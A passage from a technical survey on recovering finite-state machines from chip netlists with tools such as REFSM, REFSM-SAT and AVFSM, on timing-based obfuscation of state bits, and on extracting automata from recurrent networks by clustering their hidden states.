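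How many cases this saves depends on the logic. Suppose the next state depends on whether 30 inputs are all 1. Once the program sets one input to 0, the remaining inputs don't matter, so 31 cases cover everything. If the next state depends on the XOR of the 30 inputs, flipping any one of them changes the result, so the program has to fix all 30 every time, which makes about a billion cases.

Meade, Portillo and colleagues (2019), in *NETA*, expected REFSM to perform poorly on XORs of more than about 30 inputs, and found that it did even worse than expected. Their revision, REFSM 2, finds gates whose entire input logic feeds nothing else, and treats each such gate's output as one free input. This helped on artificial circuits built around large XORs. It made almost no difference on six more realistic designs, because large XORs are rare in control logic. Analyzing an 8051 microcontroller took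 114 seconds with either version.

Logic that compares a wide input with a constant is much easier. In *RERTL*, Portillo, Meade and colleagues ran REFSM on a malicious trigger inside an AES encryption circuit. The trigger fires when one particular 128-bit value appears. Its state machine has two states, so trying every input in each state would take 2 × 2^128 evaluations, more than 10^38. REFSM took 0.06 seconds because a single wrong bit is enough to rule out a match.

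REFSM gives the transitions and their conditions but not the controller's outputs. RERTL adds the outputs by finding the last signals that depend only on the state flip-flops, before those signals mix with other logic, and then writes the machine in Verilog. For the AES trigger, the recovered code matched the original except that the output was inverted. RERTL lists outputs by state, so it doesn't show that a Mealy output also depends on the current input.

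### Asking a solver for the next state

REFSM is still slow when each transition has very many conditions. Geist and colleagues' second tool, REFSM-SAT, avoids listing the conditions by using a SAT solver, a program that finds values of 0 and 1 that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. The formula has a variable for each wire and clauses that describe each gate.

To find the states that can follow idle, the tool sets q1 and q0 to 0 and runs the solver. Suppose the solver returns a solution with 01 as the next code. The tool adds a clause that forbids 01 as the next code and runs the solver again. The next code must now be 00, so the tool forbids that too. The third run finds no solution, which proves that idle has no other successor. The whole example takes eight runs, one for each of the five arrows and one for each of the three states to show that it has no more successors.

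The number of requests no longer depends on the number of inputs, although a single request can still take exponential time in the worst case. On real processors the difference was large:

| Netlist | REFSM 2 | REFSM-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| ibex, a 32-bit processor | 2,214.52 s | 0.31 s |
| cv32e40s, a 32-bit security processor | unfinished after 4 days | 0.79 s |
| 8051 microcontroller | 14.52 s | 0.12 s |
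| s38417, a benchmark circuit | 0.07 s | 1.56 s |
| s13207, a benchmark circuit | 0.09 s | 13.80 s |

Transitions in the ibex controller average 5.59 million conditions each, which explains REFSM's 37 minutes. The two benchmark circuits at the bottom of the table have fewer than two conditions per transition, so REFSM has little to list, while the solver has to handle a formula for the whole netlist. Running RECUT first reduced REFSM-SAT's time on s13207 to 0.44 seconds and REFSM's time on ibex to about ten minutes. The two tools recovered identical graphs for every design that REFSM finished.

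REFSM-SAT's graph has no outputs and no conditions on its arrows. An analyst would learn that idle can lead to run, but not that this happens exactly when s is 1. The solver finds one input setting that causes each transition, but a single example doesn't show which inputs matter. Geist and colleagues argue that the bare graph is often enough, for instance to judge whether a group of flip-flops is a controller, or to look for transitions missing from a known specification.

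### Working backwards with test patterns

Another family of tools uses automatic test pattern generation (ATPG), chip-testing software that finds inputs to expose manufacturing defects. One standard defect is a wire stuck at 1. To detect it, ATPG must find inputs that would make the wire 0 in a healthy chip.

*Security-Aware FSM Design Flow for Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities to Fault Attacks* (Nahiyan, Farahmandi and colleagues, 2018) uses this to find transitions. Its tool, AVFSM, selects a target state and uses an XOR gate to compare each next-state bit with the corresponding bit of the target. An OR gate combines the results, so its output is 0 only when the next state equals the target. AVFSM then uses the ATPG software to generate a test that would reveal the OR gate's output stuck at 1. Any such test consists of a current state and inputs that lead to the target.

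This search runs backwards from a target state, so it also finds transitions from codes that the machine never reaches in normal use. In the example, a search for ways into idle would find code 11, which steps to 00 on any input. A forward search from reset would not reach 11. Nahiyan and colleagues wanted these extra transitions because a disturbance, such as an overly fast clock, can push a chip into an unused code, and they needed to know which code would come next.

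AVFSM has the software generate a chosen number of different tests per target, which are not guaranteed to cover every transition. Nahiyan and colleagues report that a large enough number of tests recovered the whole graph in their experiments. The tool also reads the state flip-flops and their codes from the synthesis report, so it suits a designer checking their own chip but not an analyst who has only the netlist.

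*FSMx-Ultra* (Kibria, Farahmandi and Tehranipoor, 2022) removes that requirement by finding the state registers with graph algorithms before it applies ATPG. Its abstract reports quick and precise recovery of every FSM in 14 open-source designs, under several state encodings, but gives no run times. The preprint was marked withdrawn in April 2023, so it is weak evidence that ATPG can compete with SAT solving on speed.

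| Tool | Method | What the recovered graph lacks |
|---|---|---|
| REFSM | Fix inputs one at a time | Outputs |
| RERTL | REFSM plus a search for output signals | Outputs that also depend on the input |
| REFSM-SAT | Ask for one new next state at a time | Outputs and full conditions |
| AVFSM | Generate tests for each target state | Outputs, and a guarantee that no transition is missing |

### Extraction from three real designs

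Fyrbiak and colleagues tried the whole process, from bare netlist to graph, on an AES encryption core, a SHA-3 hashing core and a UART, which is a serial-port interface. They had added extra states to each controller as a protection against copying, so the machines were larger than the originals. On a standard laptop, the topological analysis described earlier took about two minutes to find candidates for AES, 24 minutes for SHA-3 and 17 seconds for the UART. They then extracted one machine from each:

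| Core | Candidates | Flip-flops in the machine | Input bits | Evaluations | Extraction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 2 | 6 | 16 | 2^22 | about 5 minutes |
| SHA-3 | 2 | 6 | 19 | 2^25 | about 27 minutes |
| UART | 5 | 6 | 8 | 2^14 | about 2 seconds |

The evaluation counts are upper limits, which assume that all 64 codes of six flip-flops are reachable.

Choosing between the two AES candidates took human judgement. The larger had 32 flip-flops and scored 0.971 on the control-behaviour metric, while the smaller had eight and scored 0.519. Both scored 0.625 for mutual influence. Despite its higher score, the larger candidate was a shift register, which passes bits along a row of flip-flops, rather than a controller. Each of its flip-flops fed only four gates, too few to control a complex circuit, and no subset of them all depended on each other. Extracting state-transition graphs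 could not have decided between them, because the larger candidate had 131 inputs and would have needed 2^131 evaluations for every state.

The eight-flip-flop candidate contained two groups, one of six flip-flops and one of two. All the flip-flops within each group influenced each other, which explains the candidate's score of (6² + 2²)/8² = 0.625. Fyrbiak and colleagues set aside the smaller group because they knew that their enlarged controller had far more than four states. An analyst without that knowledge would have had to extract both, although a two-bit machine adds little work.

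The SHA-3 candidates were easier to judge. The larger one, with 128 flip-flops and 2,573 inputs, belonged to the data path and scored only 0.016 for mutual influence, while the real controller scored 1.

Fyrbiak and colleagues also enlarged the SHA-3 controller in a different way, giving it nine state flip-flops and the same 19 inputs. Extraction took 17.5 minutes, less than for the six-flip-flop version. It should have taken eight times as long as for that version if all 512 codes had been reachable, but the search visited only the states reachable from three starting codes. The analysts had read these codes off the output logic, where each of three control signals is 1 for a single code.

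### Separating counters from controllers

Only one of the five UART candidates was the machine Fyrbiak and colleagues were looking for. Of the other four, one was a four-bit counter with a perfect mutual-influence score, and two were small transmit and receive controllers, each mixed with a clock divider and a countdown counter. Such mixtures are hard to avoid because a controller often has to wait for a fixed number of clock ticks, and its state bits are then wired closely to a counter.

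The transitions can help separate counter flip-flops from the rest of the state, because a counter mostly ignores its inputs. After extraction, Fyrbiak and colleagues' program searches for runs of states with only one successor each. A run starts just after a branch, or where several paths merge, and ends at a state with more than one successor. The program treats any flip-flop that changes during the run as part of a counter and removes it from the state.

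Suppose a controller has a bit w, which is 1 while it waits, and a two-bit counter. When a start signal arrives, the controller moves from 0 00 to 1 00. It then goes through 1 01, 1 10 and 1 11 and returns to 0 00, regardless of its inputs. The counter bits change during the run but w doesn't, so the program keeps w. The four waiting states become one, and the counter becomes an input that determines when the controller stops waiting.

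But a controller can also have a fixed sequence of steps, which the program can't distinguish from counting. Suppose that finish in the earlier example led to a clean-up state with code 11, which always led to idle. The fixed sequence would then consist of 10 and 11. Because q0 changes between them, the program would remove it, even though q0 is the only bit that distinguishes idle from run. Similarly, in the AES and SHA-3 cores, some of the states that Fyrbiak and colleagues had added move on regardless of the input, and the program classified all of the controller's flip-flops as part of a counter.

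### In what sense the graph is exact

For each reachable state and each input setting, the breadth-first search records exactly the next state that the gates compute. The abstraction map reads only the chosen flip-flops, and the recovered machine passes the faithfulness test at every step. REFSM and REFSM-SAT are also exact, because they skip an input setting only after showing that it can't lead anywhere new.

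This exactness depends on treating every signal at the edge of the cut as a free input, including the outputs of data flip-flops. The real chip may constrain those signals. If d comes from a flip-flop that nothing ever sets to 1, the graph still has an arrow from run to finish, but the chip never takes it. With the right reset state, the graph therefore includes every move the chip makes, and possibly some it never makes. A state flip-flop that the analyst overlooked also becomes a free input, and the next section works through the example without q1.

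The analyst can usually find the reset state from the initial values stored with an FPGA's flip-flops or from the wiring of the reset signal. If the analyst gets it wrong, every computed transition is still correct, but the search may cover the wrong part of the graph. In the example, starting from run or finish only mislabels the start state, because each of the three states can reach the others. Starting from 11 adds a fourth state that the chip never enters. A wrong start can also make the search miss states. In the enlarged SHA-3 core with nine state flip-flops, the original controller never returns to its reset state after leaving it, so a search that began in any of the controller's other states would miss the reset state.

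A wrong reset state has a different effect in Yosys, the synthesis program. If the register has no asynchronous reset, the extraction step (source code by Wolf, 2012) guesses the reset state from constants in the next-state logic. A wrong guess doesn't change the transitions, because Yosys works through a fixed list of state codes instead of searching from reset. However, it drops any transition to a code not on the list, with only a note in the log.

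A wide input bus, by contrast, can stop plain enumeration from finishing. Fyrbiak and colleagues' SHA-3 run made about 20,000 evaluations per second. At that speed, a 32-bit bus would take more than two days per state, and a 64-bit bus about 28 million years. If the controller only checks whether the bus is zero, the analyst can cut the logic just after that check and treat the check's result as a single input. The graph keeps its shape, but the analyst must work out separately what the input means.

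Even a complete graph can be too large to read. One circuit in Portillo and colleagues' tests had only 146 gates but gave a machine with 262,401 states, which REFSM extracted in about three seconds. A counter in another AES circuit gave 1,048,576 states and took 12.9 seconds. The Verilog code for that machine was 37% larger than the list of its states and transitions. For the 128-bit trigger, which has many conditions but only two states, the code was about 2% of the size of the list.

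## Why a netlist does not determine a single state machine

Brunner argues that a netlist alone doesn't determine which flip-flops hold the state. The Moore and Mealy definitions require a set of states and a transition function, but they don't specify which of a chip's flip-flops make up the state, or how closely two parts of a circuit must be connected to count as one machine. If a counter influences a controller's transitions, an analyst can include the counter in the machine's state or treat its value as an input, and both choices satisfy the definitions. The tools that look for state flip-flops nevertheless treat the task as a classification problem with a right answer. Pan and colleagues, for example, call correct identification of the state registers "instrumental" to extracting a correct FSM.

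### State or input

Take the idle-run-finish controller from the previous section, and suppose the analyst keeps q0 as the only state flip-flop. The other flip-flop, q1, then becomes an input alongside s and d. The gates that compute next q0 are the same as before, and they give a two-state machine:

| Current q0 | Inputs | Next q0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q1 = 0 and s = 1 | 1 |
| 0 | q1 = 1 or s = 0 | 0 |
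| 1 | q1 = 0 and d = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | q1 = 1 or d = 1 | 0 |

Every row describes the gates correctly. State 1 is run. State 0 merges idle with finish, because those two codes differ only in q1. If q1 counts as part of the input, this machine passes the faithfulness test. Requiring equal outputs doesn't rule out the machine either. For example, if the chip has a "finished" signal that is 1 whenever q1 is 1, a Mealy machine can reproduce it by copying its input q1 to its output.

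The two-state machine treats q1 as a free input that can be 1 at any time. In the chip, q1 is 1 only for the tick after run has received d = 1, so q0 and q1 are never both 1, which rules out four of the machine's 16 combinations of state and inputs. Some sequences never occur either. In the two-state machine, q1 could stay at 1 and hold the machine in state 0 forever, even with s at 1. With s held at 1, the real controller spends at most two ticks in a row with q0 at 0, one in finish and one in idle.

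The analyst could just as well keep q1 and treat q0 as the input, which gives a machine with the states "finish" and "not finish". Keeping both flip-flops gives the original three states, and keeping neither gives a single state. In general, n flip-flops allow 2^n such choices. Most of them are useless for understanding the chip, but all of them are consistent with its gates.

Brunner shows how much this choice can matter with b09, a benchmark circuit with 28 flip-flops. Its designer wrote a controller with four states, which two flip-flops hold. The circuit collects incoming bits in a 9-bit register and keeps an earlier word in an 8-bit register for comparison. The contents of both registers influence the controller's next state, and the controller's state influences what the registers store. The number of states in the extracted machine depends on how many of these flip-flops count as state:

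| Source of the state flip-flops | Flip-flops | States |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's source code | 2 | 4 |
| fastRELIC, keeping only candidates that can all reach each other | 5 | 21 |
| fastRELIC | 7 | 35 |
| RELIC-Tarjan, which takes the whole SCC | 19 | 262,401 |

Brunner notes that all three extracted machines contain the correct functionality. They differ in how much of the data they include. A person could read the 21-state graph but not the one with 262,401 states.

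### One machine or several

The definitions also leave open how to divide a circuit into machines. Brunner splits a set of state flip-flops into two parts, in which every flip-flop still has a feedback path, and asks which signals pass between the parts:

- **Independent parts** have no path between them in either direction.
- **Partly dependent parts** have paths in one direction only.
- **Dependent parts** have paths in both directions.

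These cases correspond to the parallel, cascade and general forms of FSM decomposition, which designers use to make circuits smaller, faster or more power-efficient. The modulo-4 counter is a cascade, because its low bit influences its high bit but not the other way round. An analyst can describe it equally accurately as one four-state machine, or as the two-state parity machine plus another two-state machine that takes the low bit as an input.

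Splitting a machine can also change its type. If a Moore machine's output depends on both parts, each part becomes a Mealy machine, since the other part's state is now one of its inputs. The number of states changes too. Two independent ten-state controllers have 20 states in total as separate machines, but up to 100 as a single machine.

Brunner considers it more reasonable to treat independent parts as two machines and dependent parts as one. For partly dependent parts, the answer depends on how strict a connection the analyst requires. A strong state flip-flop has a feedback path, and it both influences and depends on every other state flip-flop in the machine. A weak one also has a feedback path, but it needs only one of these two relations with each of the others. Both bits of the modulo-4 counter are weak but not strong, so an analyst who requires strong flip-flops would split the counter,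 and one who accepts weak flip-flops would keep it whole.

The strict rule can also remove bits that belong in a controller. In the earlier section on finding state flip-flops, the trap-state bit is weak because it influences no other state bit, and the reset-state bit is weak because it depends on no other state bit.

Brunner tried both rules on the encryption circuit with 2,994 flip-flops, whose source code describes four controllers. She took fastRELIC's candidates, removed those that broke the rule, then repeated the procedure on the removed flip-flops to look for further machines. The strict rule gave six groups, of which four contained one controller each and two contained none. The looser rule gave four groups, one of which contained two controllers. In b15, a processor benchmark with two controllers in its source code, the controllers are so closely connected that neither rule separated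 them.

### Loops much larger than the controller

Strongly connected components might seem to settle the matter, since a netlist has exactly one set of them. Brunner took 22 designs with a single controller each and compared the designer's state flip-flops with the SCC that contained most of them. Here are six of the designs:

| Design | All flip-flops | Designer's state flip-flops | Flip-flops in the SCC |
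|---|---|---|---|
| spi_axi | 555 | 9 | 9 |
| fsm | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| aes | 901 | 16 | 20 |
| b12 | 119 | 5 | 101 |
| mem_controller | 1,079 | 66 | 537 |
| cr_div | 4,172 | 4 | 2,060 |

The two sets were identical in only eight of the 22 designs. In the design called fsm, both sets have seven members, but they differ because the SCC lacks the trap-state bit and includes a flip-flop from outside the controller.

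The large SCCs arise in the same way as in b09. A data register joins the controller's SCC if its contents influence the controller's transitions and the controller influences what it stores. Brunner therefore requires a state flip-flop to be at least weakly connected to the others, but recognizes that a flip-flop with such connections may not be a state flip-flop. In cr_div, 2,060 flip-flops meet this requirement, and an analyst has no rule for picking out the designer's four state flip-flops.

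Accepting only paths that run through gates and the machine's own state flip-flops could keep some data registers out. This rule is partly circular, since it refers to the set the analyst is trying to find, but the analyst can still use it to test a proposed set. In 21 of the 22 designs, the designer's flip-flops pass this test if weak connections are allowed.

The exception is b11, the nine-state controller in which synthesis removed the leading state bit's direct feedback path. The other three bits don't depend on the leading bit, so they form a complete eight-state machine, with 1000 and 0000 merged into one state. An analyst who classified the leading bit as data would get all of the eight-state machine's transitions right. Brunner counts the leading bit as state because the designer did, and to include it she has to accept feedback paths through any flip-flop in the chip.

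Synthesis could change the idle-run-finish controller in a similar way. Code 11 never occurs there, so q1 is always 0 when q0 is 1. Synthesis can use this to simplify the function for next q1 from NOT q1 AND q0 AND d to q0 AND d. The chip behaves as before, but q1 no longer feeds back into itself through gates alone.

### Using the designer's source code as the standard

Brunner chooses the machine defined by the designer's source code and calls it "human-readable". She assumes that the machine's state flip-flops are at least weakly connected, by paths of any kind, and that the design has only one machine. If the design has several, the definition applies to each separately.

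This standard suits reverse engineering, because an analyst who wants to understand a chip will usually find the engineer's own states easier to follow than a graph that also tracks the data. But an analyst with an unknown chip can't apply it, because they don't have the source code.

Even with the source code, the state machines we identify in a circuit can depend on how the engineer wrote that code. Suppose one engineer declares a register with the values idle, run and finish. Another declares two separate flags, "running" and "finished", and writes an equation for each. Synthesis could turn both into the same gates and flip-flops. By Brunner's standard, the first description gives a three-state machine. The second contains no named states, so it is unclear whether the flags form one machine, two machines or none. Brunner acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the source code is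 only one possible implementation, which the designer selected, and that synthesis adds further choices.

If nobody wrote a description of the machine, as may be the case for a circuit found by automated search, the standard cannot be applied. The analyst can still require a faithful machine, but many candidates meet that requirement, so the choice has to depend on what the analyst will use the machine for. An analyst who wants to know whether an electrical disturbance could make an AES circuit skip encryption rounds needs the round counter in the state, but it is better left out if the goal is only to see the order of loading, encrypting and output.

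Grading flip-flops instead of sorting them into two classes can reduce the problem. Brunner notes that Geist and colleagues did this with RELIC-FUN, which rates flip-flops as high, medium or low quality by how much they affect the design's functionality. Grades suit a circuit without a sharp boundary between control and data, but the analyst still has to choose a cutoff before extracting a graph.

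### A real chip with no clear boundaries

Klix and colleagues encountered these problems in the iPhone 7 chip, where they had no source code to check against. They found 55 SCCs in its netlist. Forty-eight had three gates or fewer, while one had more than 5,000 and contained most of the circuit, so the SCCs did not help them find the controllers.

Klix and colleagues turned to manual analysis. They classified a flip-flop as control if it fed a multiplexer's select line or another flip-flop's enable input, and then examined the logic around it. They assigned 631 gates to the control logic this way, but the state machines were so interwoven that the researchers often couldn't tell which machine a gate belonged to.

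Klix and colleagues then stopped trying to divide up the control logic and observed it running instead. They placed a custom circuit board between the chip and the phone's main board, recorded the signals going in and out, and replayed the inputs in a simulation of the netlist. The simulation showed the value of every flip-flop at every clock tick, and it went through only states that the chip actually reached. Four arithmetic units, which multiply numbers and add up the results, did almost all of the data processing, each repeating a sequence of operations. For each step, the researchers traced where the operands came from. They wrote the results as equations and then as a Python script, and checked the script's outputs against the recorded ones.

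They thus recovered the algorithm without building a state-transition graph or deciding where one machine ended and the next began. The method suits a chip with one fixed job and typical inputs that are easy to record. It would be a poor way to look for a hidden function, because a recording of normal use is very unlikely to contain a trigger like the 128-bit value that activated the malicious AES circuit in the previous section.

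Karadağ and colleagues write that control and data "often" end up in one large SCC in real designs, whereas several identification methods assume a small, separable one. They cite only the iPhone study as evidence. Brunner's benchmarks add some support, since about half the flip-flops in cr_div and mem_controller lie in the controller's SCC, but eight of her designs don't have this problem. It is unclear how common the problem is in commercial chips.

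### A state bit without a flip-flop

So far, the netlist has contained every bit of the state. *TimingCamouflage+* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that instead stores a bit in the delay of a signal. Normally, a signal leaves one flip-flop, passes through some gates and reaches the next flip-flop within one clock period. The defence removes a flip-flop from the middle of a longer path and slows the path down so that the signal still reaches the end on the same tick as before. For a while, two successive values travel along the path at once.

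Let T be the clock period. The delay of every path through the removed flip-flop's position must satisfy

T + hold time ≤ delay ≤ 2T − setup time

A flip-flop's input must stay steady for a short time before each clock tick, called the setup time, and for a short time after it, called the hold time. If the path is too fast, the second value overwrites the first before the flip-flop at the end has stored it. If the path is too slow, the first value arrives too late to be stored at its tick.

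The shortened version of the idle-run-finish controller shows what this does to a recovered machine. Suppose the designer removes q1 and delays the signal q0 AND d by the right amount. The chip still goes from run through finish to idle. An analyst who reads the netlist in the usual way will assume that q0 AND d takes effect immediately, and the remaining gates then simplify to

next q0 = (NOT q0 AND s) OR (q0 AND NOT d)

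This is a two-state machine that goes straight from run to idle when d is 1. Like the machine that treated q1 as an input, it has no separate finish state, but this one is wrong. With s and d both held at 1, it alternates between run and idle, while the chip repeats run, finish, idle. Even a perfect search finds the wrong transitions, because the netlist omits the delay that determines them.

Brunner applied the defence to state machines. The defence can't remove a flip-flop that feeds back into itself through gates alone, because that would leave a loop of gates with nothing to hold its value steady between ticks. She developed two methods that first redesign the controller so that the chosen flip-flop has no such loop, one for one-hot codes and one mainly for binary codes. On a four-state example with one-hot encoding, she hid each of the four state flip-flops in turn, and every extracted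 graph was wrong, including one that showed only a single state.

The binary version of the same example has two state bits, and hiding one of them failed because the redesign had added a control signal with its own flip-flop. This signal carried the same information as the hidden bit, so the extraction still recovered the original machine, with different state codes. Brunner notes that a designer can predict such failures and hide the other bit instead, which worked in this example.

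An analyst who suspects the trick can try to measure the delays, but Zhang and colleagues point out that estimates from images of a chip are imprecise. If the clock period is 10 nanoseconds and the estimates are off by up to 10%, an analyst can't tell whether a path with a true delay between about 9.1 and 11.1 nanoseconds takes more or less than one period. The designer gives the hidden paths delays in this range, which many ordinary paths in a well-optimised chip also have.

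The analyst could also test the doubtful paths on a real chip. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues prefer hidden paths that look like false paths. A path is false if no input could send a change along it when the netlist is read in the usual way, so the analyst can't find a test for the hidden paths. They are also hard to distinguish from the many real false paths in ordinary circuits, such as the 728,262 in the benchmark s13207.

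Zhang and colleagues argued that these attacks would be impractical but did not test them. According to Brunner, other researchers had already responded to the first version of the defence, from 2018, by developing TimingSAT, which attacks it with a SAT solver. False paths, large designs and a lack of precise timing information all greatly increase the computation TimingSAT needs, but a 2023 extension of the attack identifies and removes false paths.

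## Extracting automata by grouping a recurrent network's hidden states

A recurrent network has no flip-flops for an analyst to sort into control and data, and two different strings rarely leave it in exactly the same hidden state. Researchers have therefore recovered automata by running the network, recording its hidden states and treating each group of similar ones as one state. This grouping is an abstraction map as defined in the first section, but it comes from samples of the network's behaviour.

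The method works only if hidden states that behave alike also lie close together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) hypothesize in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* that this holds for well-trained networks, whose hidden states should already form separate clusters that correspond to the states of some DFA.

### From vectors to a machine

Most versions of the method have the same steps:

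1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Divide the space of hidden states into regions. Each region that contains a recorded hidden state becomes a state of the machine, and the region of the initial hidden state becomes the start state.
3. Label each region "yes" or "no" according to the classifier's answers there.
4. For each region and each symbol, look up which region the network went to next.
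5. If hidden states in one region went to different regions on the same symbol, choose one successor or redraw the regions.
6. Minimize the machine by merging states that no continuation can tell apart.

The made-up parity network from the first section is small enough to follow by hand. Its hidden state is a single number h, which starts at 0.5 and becomes tanh(3h) on a 0 and tanh(−3h) on a 1. Over all strings of up to three symbols, the analyst records 15 hidden states with seven different values: 0.5, ±0.905, ±0.991 and ±0.995. Suppose the analyst cuts the range from −1 to 1 into five equal intervals. Only three of them contain any values:

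| Region | Recorded values | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 (start) | 0.5 | top | bottom | yes |
| 0.6 to 1 (top) | 0.905, 0.991, 0.995 | top | bottom | yes |
| −1 to −0.6 (bottom) | −0.905, −0.991, −0.995 | bottom | top | no |

The start region and the top region have the same output and the same successors. Minimization merges them, which leaves the two-state parity machine.

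### One region with two successors

A badly placed boundary does more harm than an unnecessary one. Suppose the analyst instead uses two regions, "high" for values above 0.95 and "low" for everything else. The low region then contains 0.5, 0.905 and every negative value. On a 1, the positive values in low lead to values in low, while the negative ones lead to values in high, so low has two successors for the same symbol. The extracted machine's transitions therefore look random even though the network is deterministic.

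Wang and colleagues resolve such conflicts by keeping the most frequent of the recorded transitions. Here, a 1 leads from low to high three times and from low to low twice, so they would keep the arrow to high. A 0 leads from low to low in four cases out of five, so they would keep the arrow to low. From high, a 0 always leads to high and a 1 always leads to low. The result has exactly the arrows of the parity machine. However, the network starts at 0.5, which is in low, and it outputs "no" for seven of the nine values recorded there. The extracted machine therefore starts on "no" and misclassifies every string.

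An older rule, which Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles used in 1996, follows only one sample from each region. Weiss and colleagues describe it as a search from the initial hidden state that stops wherever it enters a region it has already visited. With the same two regions, the search starts at 0.5 and finds that both successors, 0.905 and −0.905, are also in the low region, so it stops with a one-state machine that accepts everything. Because the search follows only one vector from the region, the analyst never learns of a conflict.

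Any reasonable clustering program would separate positive from negative values here. In a hundred dimensions, an analyst can't see where the boundaries should be, and a conflict may be the only sign that a boundary is misplaced.

### From three hidden units to the Tomita grammars

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, gave early evidence that hidden states form useful clusters. They trained an Elman network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small finite-state grammar. Each of the grammar's five letters occurs in two places with different possible successors, so the network cannot predict correctly from the current letter alone. After 60,000 training strings, the network correctly accepted or rejected all of 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It also predicted every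 legal successor in strings of more than 100 letters.

Cleeremans and colleagues then grouped the hidden states by similarity. The main clusters matched the nodes of the grammar, regardless of the letter the network had just read. But within a cluster, hidden states were also grouped by the path that had led to the node, which a finite-state machine's state would not record. Networks with more hidden units than they needed could pass the same tests without forming clusters that matched the nodes.

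Networks sometimes use such leftover path information. In another experiment, Cleeremans and colleagues limited the strings to eight letters and trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 of the 43 legal strings. The network correctly allowed two next letters after TSSXXV but only one after TSSSXXV, which leads to the same grammar node and is one letter longer. It used small differences between hidden states to keep track of the length. Grouping the hidden states by grammar node would have averaged those differences away.

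Giles and colleagues turned clusters into automata in the early 1990s. They used second-order networks, in which the weights multiply products of hidden values and inputs:

h_i(t+1) = g(sum over j and k of W_ijk h_j(t) x_k(t))

Here g is a squashing function that keeps each value between 0 and 1. If exactly one input is 1 at a time, symbol k selects its own weight matrix, much as a symbol selects a column in a DFA's transition table.

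Omlin and Giles formed regions by dividing the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals. With two intervals split at 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). In general, q intervals and n hidden units give qⁿ regions. If q is 2, the networks with eight hidden units on which they demonstrated the method have 256 regions, and a network with 100 hidden units has about 10^30. The search visits only some of these regions, but a cluster of hidden vectors that crosses several boundaries still splits into many states.

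The standard test for these methods is the Tomita grammars, a set of seven languages that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. The state counts below include the "dead" state, which some of the machines enter once a string can no longer become acceptable.

| Grammar | Accepted strings | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 |
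| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | Numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these may be missing) | 5 |

These machines are tiny, but an experimenter knows the right answer for each. They also differ in difficulty for reasons other than their number of states. In grammar 5, flipping any single bit of an accepted string makes it unacceptable, so the network can't classify strings by rough similarity.

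### Choosing the number of clusters

Later work mostly replaced the grid with clustering, often k-means. The analyst picks a number K, and the program places K centres so that the recorded hidden states lie close to their nearest centre. The number of regions no longer depends on the number of hidden units.

If K is too small, k-means puts hidden states that behave differently into one cluster, which creates the conflicts described above. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the large side, since minimization can later merge any redundant clusters. They also measured cluster separation with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. The score was poor and unstable for K below about 6 and changed little above that.

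They trained ten second-order networks on each Tomita grammar and extracted a DFA from each network with every K from 3 to 15, for 130 extractions per grammar. They counted an extraction as successful only if the DFA classified every test string correctly. On average, 75% of extractions succeeded, ranging from 50% on grammar 3 to 100% on grammar 1. Some failures were unavoidable because no DFA with three or four states can recognise grammar 3. Most of the variation between networks with different random starting values disappeared once K was large enough.

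*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same group, compared several architectures with similar numbers of parameters. All of them learned their training strings perfectly, but on grammars 5 and 6 only second-order networks and a close relative, which also multiplies hidden values by inputs, ever yielded a correct DFA. Elman networks failed, as did LSTMs and GRUs, two widely used designs with gates that control what the network remembers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gates may let these networks distinguish states even when the hidden states are not spatially separated, which would cause any clustering based on distance to fail.

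The architecture can't be the whole explanation, at least for Elman networks. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, ran k-means on Elman networks and recovered the correct DFA for grammars 1 to 6. They used 100 hidden units, trained the networks on the correct answer after every symbol instead of only at the end of the string, and set K to 20, above the range Wang and colleagues had tried. Any of these differences could have helped.

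Weiss and colleagues object that the analyst fixes the partition before extraction starts, and the method cannot detect when that partition is too coarse. In practice, people try several values of K and keep the DFA that scores best on a test set. Weiss and colleagues developed extraction by queries partly to avoid this.

### A correct DFA from an incorrect network

The test set can mislead, because an extracted DFA can match the language without matching the network's behavior. In their 2017 experiments, Wang and colleagues extracted DFAs at different stages of training. They trained the networks on strings of at most 15 symbols but also tested them on strings of 200. After 40 passes through the training data for grammar 4, one network classified all short test strings correctly but fewer than 1% of the long ones, yet the DFA they extracted from it was completely correct. Grammar 4 excludes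 strings containing 000, and nearly every random string of 200 bits contains 000, so the network must have been accepting almost all the strings it should have rejected.

The network behaves like the drifting example in the first section, which answers correctly until small errors add up. Wang and colleagues recorded hidden states only on short strings, where these errors are still small. The regions and the majority vote then remove the errors, because a DFA returns to exactly the same state each time.

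Wang and colleagues also found cases where both the network and the DFA were wrong. Two networks with nine hidden units, trained on grammars 3 and 4, classified all short test strings correctly, while the DFAs extracted from them scored 93% and 98%. On longer strings, the networks became less accurate and the DFAs more accurate. They think the DFAs improved partly because most long strings are unacceptable under these grammars, and the faulty DFAs reject most of the same strings as the correct ones.

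They present this as a possible way to improve a network's handling of long sequences, which is reasonable if the aim is to recover the grammar. But for predicting what the network will do, the extracted DFA is misleading in exactly the cases where the network fails. A fair test of faithfulness compares the DFA's answers with the network's, including on strings longer than those used for extraction.

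### Merging states instead of drawing regions

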